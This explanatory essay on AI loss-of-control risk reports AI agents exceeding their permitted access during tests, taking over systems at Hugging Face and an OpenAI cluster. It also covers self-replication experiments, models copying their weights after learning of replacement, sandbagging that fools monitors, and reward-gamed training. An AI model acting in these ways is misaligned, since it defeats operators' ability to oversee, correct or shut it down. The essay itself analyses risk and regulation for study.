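Nobody knows how often AI agents do harm that their operators did not intend. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, counted 59 public reports of them between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 12% of the reports gave the exact model and version. The count leaves out incidents that companies did not notice or did not disclose. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is not public for most of these systems.

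### How people regained control

In all three of the summer's disclosures, people stopped the agents soon after understanding what was happening, but took much longer to notice it.

| Who was running the test | Start of the outside activity | When the operator found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 9 (takeover of the customer's application on Modal) | July 19 | 10 days |
| Anthropic | April (earliest incident) | July 24 | About 3 months |
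| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |

AISI ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the day its review turned up suspicious transcripts. Neither of the two victims Anthropic was able to contact had noticed the break-in. Hugging Face did notice the attack on it, and cut the agents off on July 13, almost a week before OpenAI's own alarm. Human intervention only partly explains why that attack subsided, because many of the agents' runs had already ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine.

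OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, security staff rebuilt the affected system, unknowingly erasing the board, and then allowed testing to resume. Agents had a new board by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

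Between July 13 and July 19, agents also gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported the isolated environments where agents work. OpenAI then stopped the test runs, locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and paused some training of new models. Nobody reported a copy of the model running anywhere else.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators wrote in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last one people get. The incident can also be read less alarmingly, since the agents behaved badly for weeks but lost everything they had gained once they were shut down. The shutdown worked because the models were running on machines that OpenAI controlled and because somebody eventually noticed the problem. An agent with administrator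 access to its operator's systems might undermine both conditions by disabling an alarm or copying a model to machines the operator doesn't control. These agents are not reported to have done either, but their access was much wider than OpenAI had intended.

### Could a model copy itself to another machine?

A model that can install itself on someone else's computers is much harder to shut down, because people have to find and stop every copy. AISI measures the necessary skills separately in a set of tests called RepliBench. These skills include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

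These are averages over simplified tasks. The models were best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. To escape in practice, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without being detected. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in practice, or that it would try.

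In a newer experiment, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined the steps by telling agents to break into a second computer and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so agents running on them could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

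| Model doing the copying | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 33% | 27% |

The researchers report success rates that exclude refusals, which suits a measurement of ability. The last column is better for estimating what a model would do when told to copy itself. Refusals more than halved the success rates of GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model. Claude's rates rose steeply within a year in both columns. However, the targets were easy, since each had one deliberate weakness of a common type and nobody was defending it.

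The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next target. The researchers then ended the experiment.

A program spreads this way only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs about three attempts to make another, which is not many if vulnerable machines are plentiful. But each machine in this chain had an AI accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most home and office computers lack one, so a model of this kind would have to spread mainly through data centres, where owners might notice unauthorised use of an expensive chip. Smaller models can run on ordinary hardware, though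 so far they have been less capable.

A model's ability to copy itself also matters less if it never tries to do so unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI had "not yet" seen evidence of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found something close to spontaneous copying under artificial conditions. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a group of servers. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developer would replace them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had wide access for days and used it to pursue a test score. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs to help the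 group, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

Tests like these could be falsely reassuring if models deliberately did badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It had not caught any model doing so without being told to, but its detection methods became less accurate on harder tasks, so this is weak evidence that the most capable systems don't sandbag.

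### Is AI research speeding itself up?

These incidents provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. The best evidence on that comes from inside the companies. Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models carry out, and estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026. The company rates itself, so outsiders cannot check the figure or where it draws the line between leading work and assisting with it.

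AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This is consistent with what Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published account of the model's abilities and risks. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops from better AI to faster AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In terms of Bostrom's equation, most of the effort still comes from outside the system.

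The Hugging Face investigation is an example of people handing research over to AI. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of computing. METR says the work would have been impossible in the time available without this help. But the AI analysts missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied about what it read, but they were not confident they would have caught it.

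## Are these concerns premature?

People regained control in every incident of 2026, and AI systems are not yet speeding up their own development by much. Someone can accept all of that evidence and still think it too early for laws against a loss of control. But people who call the concern premature may mean any of four things:

- Superhuman AI is so far off that work on it now is wasted.
- The methods that developers use today will not produce it, however much compute they add.
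- AI spreads through society slowly, so ordinary institutions can adapt to it as they adapted to electricity.
- Nobody yet knows what a good rule would require, so an early one would fix mistakes in place and draw attention from harms that AI is already doing.

A fact that counts against one of these arguments can support another. If AI is improving quickly, superhuman systems are probably closer, but a rule written for last year's models will also go out of date sooner.

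### Is superhuman AI far off?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. This was a reasonable objection, because people can't write good policy for a problem they know so little about, and trying takes time away from existing problems. In 2015, the best AI systems could label photographs and transcribe speech, and hardly anyone could have said what a rule for AI agents should contain.

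The comparison fits 2026 less well, because companies are now trying to build what Ng thought too distant to discuss. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) doubts most of the alarming predictions but notes that many companies say they are racing towards recursive self-improvement, and he takes them seriously. They may still be a long way from succeeding, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long it will take.

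| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Kokotajlo | An automated coder exists | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | An automated coder exists | Median mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting website | "Weakly general AI" exists | August 2028 |
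| Metaculus | The first general AI system exists | October 2032 |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasts for an automated coder come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 question list.

The forecast dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different events. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Metaculus's question about the first general system also requires a robot that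 can assemble a model car, which the panel's definition does not require.

None of these is a forecast of when people might lose control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have fallen far short of the panel's definition of AGI. So would a system that did better AI research than any person but cost ten times as much. The automated coder is closest to the mechanism that worries people, because it is a step towards AI research without people. But a company could have one and still be able to switch it off.

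The panel's 80% is the median expert's estimate of the chance that most panelists will one day agree that AGI exists, not the chance that it will exist. A panelist who has no doubts about AGI herself should still give a low number if she expects stubborn colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* treated an earlier question of this type as a direct probability, and the institute revised the report after a reader pointed this out. If agreement does come before 2100, the experts put a 25% chance on its coming by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of agreement by 2039. Even this fairly conservative panel considers AGI less remote than a crowded Mars.

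Its members may also have been too cautious. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. Together, these forecasts imply that the horizon will more than double in eight months and then take about three years or more to do so again. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

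Kokotajlo's group has made mistakes in the other direction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in their scenario *AI 2027*. Their August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also includes a model simple enough to check by hand. Call the speed-up that programmers at AI companies get from AI u, so that u = 2 means they work twice as fast. The model assumes that the gain, u − 1, keeps doubling at a constant rate until u reaches the level of an automated coder:

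months left = doubling time × log₂((u needed − 1) / (u now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2 now, that an automated coder corresponds to u = 20, and that the doubling time is 5 months. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive 5 × log₂(19) months, or about 21 months, from August 2026, though different estimates would give a different date.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 10 months |
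|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 times | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 1.04 times | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |

The two lower speed-ups are the ends of the range METR found in a study of programmers. METR thinks this range is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the gain doubles every 5 months, a 25-fold disagreement about its size today moves the date by only about two years. The assumption that the gain will keep doubling matters more, and Narayanan gives a reason to doubt it. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and he thinks AI hardly shortens the rest, such as working out what customers need and taking responsibility for what gets released. If so, even instant coding would make engineers only 1.5 times as productive, and a company would still need many of them.

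The group forecast the arrival of the automated coder using three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue, and got similar dates from each. The same three people chose the inputs, and they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views, so the agreement adds less support than three independent forecasts would. They also now make their forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates are not predictions of what will happen under regulation.

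### Would waiting for proof leave enough time?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and enforcement against general-purpose models began in August 2026, five years and three months later. A government that waits for proof before it starts on a law like this will be in time only if:

date of proof + time to make the law ≤ date of danger

If the danger arrives with an automated coder in mid-2028, work on such a law needed to begin by spring 2023; if the coder arrives in mid-2030, work needed to begin by spring 2025. Metaculus's date for a general AI system would allow a start as late as summer 2027, and the expert panel's median of 2050 would allow one around 2045. The panel's median therefore leaves ample time to wait, but the automated-coder forecasts leave none unless the danger comes some years after the coder.

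Five years is slow because the Act is a long law on many subjects and the governments of 27 countries had to negotiate it. A narrow law that took 18 months from October 2026 would be in force by April 2028, just before Kokotajlo's median. A US president can act faster by executive order, but the next president can cancel the order just as fast, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI.

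The calculation also depends on what counts as proof. If only an actual loss of control counts, any law passed in response will come too late to prevent it. If a pattern of smaller failures is enough, the incidents of 2026 may qualify, and people who still want to wait should say what further evidence would change their minds.

The Act's history also shows a benefit of starting early. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added the rules during the negotiations, after such models had become prominent. Starting early did not ensure that anyone foresaw what would need regulating, but it meant that legislators already had a bill under way to which they could add the rules.

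### Can present methods get there?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models do not understand the physical world or plan properly, and that predicting text will not teach them to do either. He still held this position in September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy reported that he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in this view because he is developing a rival approach, while companies that sell language models have a commercial interest in the opposite view.

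LeCun expects that machines will eventually surpass people by other methods, and a developer who switched to one would still need a way to correct and stop the system it built. His objection is therefore a reason to expect the problem later, after the missing inventions have been made, but it gives little reason to think that the problem will never arise.

Narayanan offers a more detailed version of this argument. He argues that present systems do much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at tasks that call for creativity or judgement. He thinks this is partly because people improve how they represent a problem as they work on it, which today's models cannot do. He calls these hypotheses that need testing, and has helped to test them by giving agents research questions that human teams had already worked on but not published. Kirgis and colleagues reported two such cases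 in July 2026. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the problems rejected both results. There were only two cases, and the researchers were comparing the agents' work with their own.

He also finds that AI agents have become much more capable over about two years, while their reliability has risen by only five or ten percentage points. By reliability he means, among other things, doing the same thing each time and failing in ways that people can repair. Such slow gains in reliability are a good reason to expect slower automation of hospitals and banks. They don't reduce concerns about control, because an agent that is very capable but not very predictable is harder to supervise.

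For most of the skills an agent would need to escape, success can also be checked. A test can show whether a program has broken into a locked server or whether a copied model answers requests. Narayanan himself expects that AI systems could soon greatly improve their own speed and efficiency, because those are easy to measure. So even if present methods never produce a humanlike mind, they might produce systems that are very good at breaking into computers.

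### Could ordinary institutions keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be as important as electricity and to take decades to have its full effect. They distinguish four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people try the products, and organisations gradually rebuild their work around them. Laboratory progress can speed up the first step without much affecting the last.

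Their main example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years after the first central power station, once companies had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Adoption of AI can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, for good reason. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

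If power passes to AI only as fast as organisations hand it over, governments can regulate each use as it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which covers licences, bans on open-weight models and other attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors. Their main example is computer worms. When worms first spread, teenagers could knock major websites offline. Better software and faster repairs eventually provided an effective defence, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

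The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concluded that AI's economic effects so far are normal but its dangers may not be. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from new tools as attackers do.

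An escaped agent would not have to wait for organizations to adopt it either. No hospital or bank had adopted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, yet its agents reached other companies' computers. Slow adoption protects people well against a gradual handover of decisions, but it does little to stop a system that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it.

Rules also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast relies on limits to how fast AI is adopted, and they say that the American medical device regulator and the EU's AI Act enforce some of those limits. Their argument therefore cannot support leaving AI unregulated, and they don't use it that way. Narayanan said in July 2026 that it is "already dystopian" to imagine AI systems owning and running companies, whatever the systems' goals, and that preventing this will take policy and politics.

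He also said the whole framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that even this would transform the economy quickly, because new medicines would still need years of clinical trials. That is convincing about medicine, but control over AI systems could weaken even if drug trials took as long as they do now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and people outside the developers might not know that it had begun.

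Resilience also needs money and organisation. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor called the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and listed schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. If resilience is mostly missing, its advocates cannot cite it as a reason why nothing else is needed yet.

Their 2026 essay offers a useful test for proposed rules. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal making of laws. A reporting duty passed by a legislature scores low on all three. A cap scores high at least on acting in advance. Whether a rule burdens the responsible party depends on whether it addresses misuse or loss of control. A company is directly responsible when its own agents break out of its own test, but only indirectly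 connected to a burglary that its model helped someone commit. By this test, rules for AI developers are therefore less extraordinary when they address loss of control than when they address misuse.

### Do regulators know what to require?

Someone could expect superhuman AI by 2030 and still oppose early rules because they think the rules would be bad. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI under uncertainty, describes a libertarian approach, Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation", in which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but otherwise leave developers alone. Supporters of this approach cite nuclear energy, a useful technology that they think stayed small because fear of accidents led to heavy regulation.

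Narayanan and Kapoor add two cases from computing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online, though the version that passed was much narrower. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and sought a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of these efforts, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. In both cases, officials were right that criminals would use the technology but badly misjudged how to respond.

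Mistakes like these can last because some people come to benefit from the rules. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. A large developer that has already paid for a compliance department may come to like a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Legislative attention is limited too. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the harms that matter most if AI is a normal technology. A legislature that passes only one AI bill in a decade, and devotes it to superintelligence, neglects people whom automated systems are treating unfairly now. The two priorities do conflict, but how much depends on the measure. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a biased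 hiring system as easily as an AI agent that has escaped human control, whereas a cap on the largest training runs would not address the hiring system and might worsen the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

Not knowing the right rule is a strong argument against telling developers how to build a model, but a weak one against asking what they have built, since an official can ask how large a training run was without knowing how large is too large. Lawfare made this case for the 2023 executive order, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any earlier model had used. The reports would show officials what companies were building and the risks involved. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that "delay carries its own risks", even though uncertainty tempts governments to wait.

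### The pause that never happened

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

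The laboratories carried on and have since released many systems stronger than GPT-4, which hundreds of millions of people use for schoolwork, programming and writing letters. This is the sceptics' strongest evidence. Well-informed people said that the next step was too risky, yet developers have taken it several times and civilisation has survived. Had governments made GPT-4 a permanent ceiling, everyone would have lost those uses, and it is hard so far to name a catastrophe that the ceiling would have prevented.

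Defenders of the letter can say that it asked for a pause of only six months. But the same reasoning would have supported an extension, because nobody would have had proof of safety in September 2023 either.

A better reply is that the absence of disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers have released four generations of stronger systems since the letter. If each had carried a 50% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all four would have been about 6%, so the record is strong evidence against the view that disaster was likely soon. If each had carried a 5% risk, the chance would have been 81%. Someone who began undecided between a 5% risk and no risk should now be only about 55% confident that there is no risk. Later systems are also more capable, and more of them act on their own, so a good record with chatbots is weaker evidence about agents.

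The letter also called for governments to track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, but this request drew much less attention. Tracking them from 2023 would not have kept GPT-5 from anyone, and governments would have had three years of records by the summer of 2026.

### Acting early when the danger is uncertain

The two requests in the letter differ most in what they cost if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

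| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | A cap could buy time to solve the problem. Reporting stops nothing by itself, but gives officials warning and lets them act sooner. | A cap costs years of medicines, products and research. Reporting costs staff time and some confidentiality. |
| **Wait** | Officials start with no records and little expertise, and a law may take years. | Nobody pays for a rule that nobody needed. |

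Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the net benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a cap would prevent 5,000 units of harm if the danger is real and waste 1,000 if it isn't. The cap is worth having only if the chance that the danger is real is above about 17%. Suppose reporting would prevent 200 units of harm if the danger is real and waste 1 if it isn't. Reporting is worth having if that chance is above about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but reporting is justified at a much lower probability than the cap whenever its waste is smaller by a much larger factor than its benefit. Someone who puts the chance at 3% can consistently oppose the cap and support reporting.

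Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and guesses differ by a factor of ten or more. They prefer policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The two approaches agree on reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, early warning systems and duties to report harmful events. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, also supports independent audits, more government capacity to track AI, and measures to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

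Some people in the industry also agree. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares such proposals to fitting a vehicle with pedals and sensors so that the driver can slow down in a crisis. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to do the reporting. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, says the case for building this capacity early assumes, among other things, a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. Someone who is sure there is no such possibility can reasonably wait, but the wide spread of expert forecasts makes it hard to be sure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. It also found that about half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts and the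 other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The threshold for reporting is low only if reporting does not lead to stronger controls. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that modest controls will grow, and they ask advocates of strong measures to say where they would stop. In the example above, suppose that reporting creates a 10% chance of an eventual cap. The expected waste rises from 1 unit to 101 and the expected benefit from 200 to 700, so reporting is worthwhile only if p is above about 13%, which is not far below the threshold for the cap itself. A legislature can reduce this fear by specifying in the law how officials may use the reports and requiring a new vote for anything more.

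## Does the amount of computing power show how dangerous a system is?

Requiring reports of large training runs is useful only if those are the runs officials need to know about. Legislators chose training compute to decide which runs must be reported largely because officials can measure it and estimate it before a model exists. Even defenders of this choice say compute is only a rough indicator of danger, and critics think the relationship is becoming too weak to be useful.

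### Why regulators chose compute

Developers need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) rates each of these, and the finished model, on four properties that make something practical to regulate.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
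| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find an input to AI development. A site for training frontier models needs permits, cooling and a great deal of power, and only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, whereas a new algorithm can be stored in a file on one researcher's laptop. Excludability is how easily someone can stop others from using an input. The owner of a chip can disconnect a customer, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once somebody has published them. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

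Computing power is more quantifiable than data or algorithms. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, but a terabyte of text may be excellent or worthless, and there is no agreed unit for the value of an algorithmic idea. The last property is that computing power has few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Data, by contrast, comes from all over the internet, and researchers in many countries publish algorithms.

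All four properties describe how easily a government can find, measure or withhold compute. They would be true even if compute had nothing to do with danger, so the case for a threshold also needs evidence that models trained with more compute are more dangerous.

### From compute to danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links compute to risk in three steps: more compute goes with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

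The first step is the most regular. A model's error at predicting the next word (its "loss") falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is:

error = E + A / C^b

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much by about 21%. These gains are small relative to their cost, but developers can predict them before paying for a larger run.

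A model's abilities improve less smoothly than its error falls. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), early models in OpenAI's development of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that gets most of a sum right. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. For example, an agent that completes most of the steps needed to break into a server still has no access to it.

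Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes the fullest case against relying on these predictions. She points out that scaling laws often rest on fewer than 100 models, and that researchers have shown them to hold only for error, while the results for practical tasks are unclear. Code writing is an exception, and has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. This matters for loss of control because an agent that breaks into other machines does so largely by writing code.

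The third step is the weakest, because risk also depends on who uses a model, how well others defend themselves, and how the developer trained it to behave. Hooker imagines two models trained with the same compute, only one of which has had safety training; a compute threshold treats them alike. Training can also make a model's behavior worse, and counting operations would not have revealed that one of OpenAI's training runs was reinforcing cheating.

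Uncertainty accumulates across the three steps, so three fairly strong links can combine into a weak one. As an invented example, suppose each step had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk. Compute can still distinguish extremes. Nobody needs to worry that a model trained with 10^20 FLOP, which takes one H100 about three days, will run a hacking campaign today. Compute is much less useful for comparing the risk of two models trained with slightly less and slightly more than 10^26 FLOP.

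### Smaller models that overtake larger ones

Hooker's main evidence is a public leaderboard of freely downloadable language models. Over two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose from about 39% to 77%. More and more large models scored below the best small one. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion.

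Comparisons like this exaggerate the case against thresholds, because parameters are not compute. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of text processed

By this formula, training a model of 8 billion parameters takes as much compute as training one of 180 billion if the smaller model is trained on 22.5 times as much text. Developers have moved toward training smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used nearly as much compute in training, or more.

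Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, defended thresholds on the grounds that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is no longer reliably true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI has not published either compute figure, but if the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

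The self-copying experiment by Air and colleagues showed a similar reversal, though again in parameters rather than compute. The newer Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, did better than the older one, with 122 billion, even when refusals were excluded.

Compute still matters, and GPT-5 required an enormous training run by the standards of anyone outside the leading companies. But the examples show that a compute threshold cannot rank models close to the frontier, where regulators would most like a ranking.

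### Gains that training compute leaves out

Developers can improve a model after the main stage of training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems or teaching it to use software tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 20. Adjusting a finished model for particular tasks usually took only about 1% of the compute used in the main stage, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among language models.

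They therefore recommended counting only the main stage, because the other stages added little to the total and including them would force developers to recalculate it for every small revision. This advice suited 2024 better than 2026. If a developer used as much computing power on the later stages as on the main one, this method would miss half of the total. The EU's AI Act instead counts all the computing power a developer uses to improve a model before release, which takes more work but is harder to avoid.

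A developer or user can also give a finished model more compute each time it works on a problem. The model may use it to write out longer reasoning, or to try many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a server on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and it can tell when it has succeeded. With no further training, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

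*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more compute at inference "threatens to break" the threshold approach, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. The paper also says that the benefit of longer inference levels off unless researchers find ways to use it, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. The paper considers counting inference compute toward the total, but a model's legal status would then depend on what each user did with it. Another option is to add a second threshold below the one at 10^26 FLOP, which would make most sense for models that can make good use of long reasoning.

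The computing power available for inference also determines how many copies of a system can work at once. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and the number of copies affects how hard such an attack is to contain. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It still describes a training threshold as a useful way to pick out models for attention, but not as a system for governing what happens once they exist.

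### Copying a large model into a small one

In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to write many answers, then trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training.

Suppose a teacher model took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each word it writes. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per word, so generating a trillion words of answers would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on those answers would take another 6 × 10^22. The total, 2.6 × 10^23, is about a quarter of 1% of the compute used to train the teacher. The student would be far below the threshold even under a law that, like the EU's, counts the compute used to produce training text.

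Distillation helps regulators in one way, because somebody must train the teacher model first. If dangerous abilities first appear in very large models and reach small ones later, a computing threshold gives officials early warning, even if it cannot stop those abilities from spreading.

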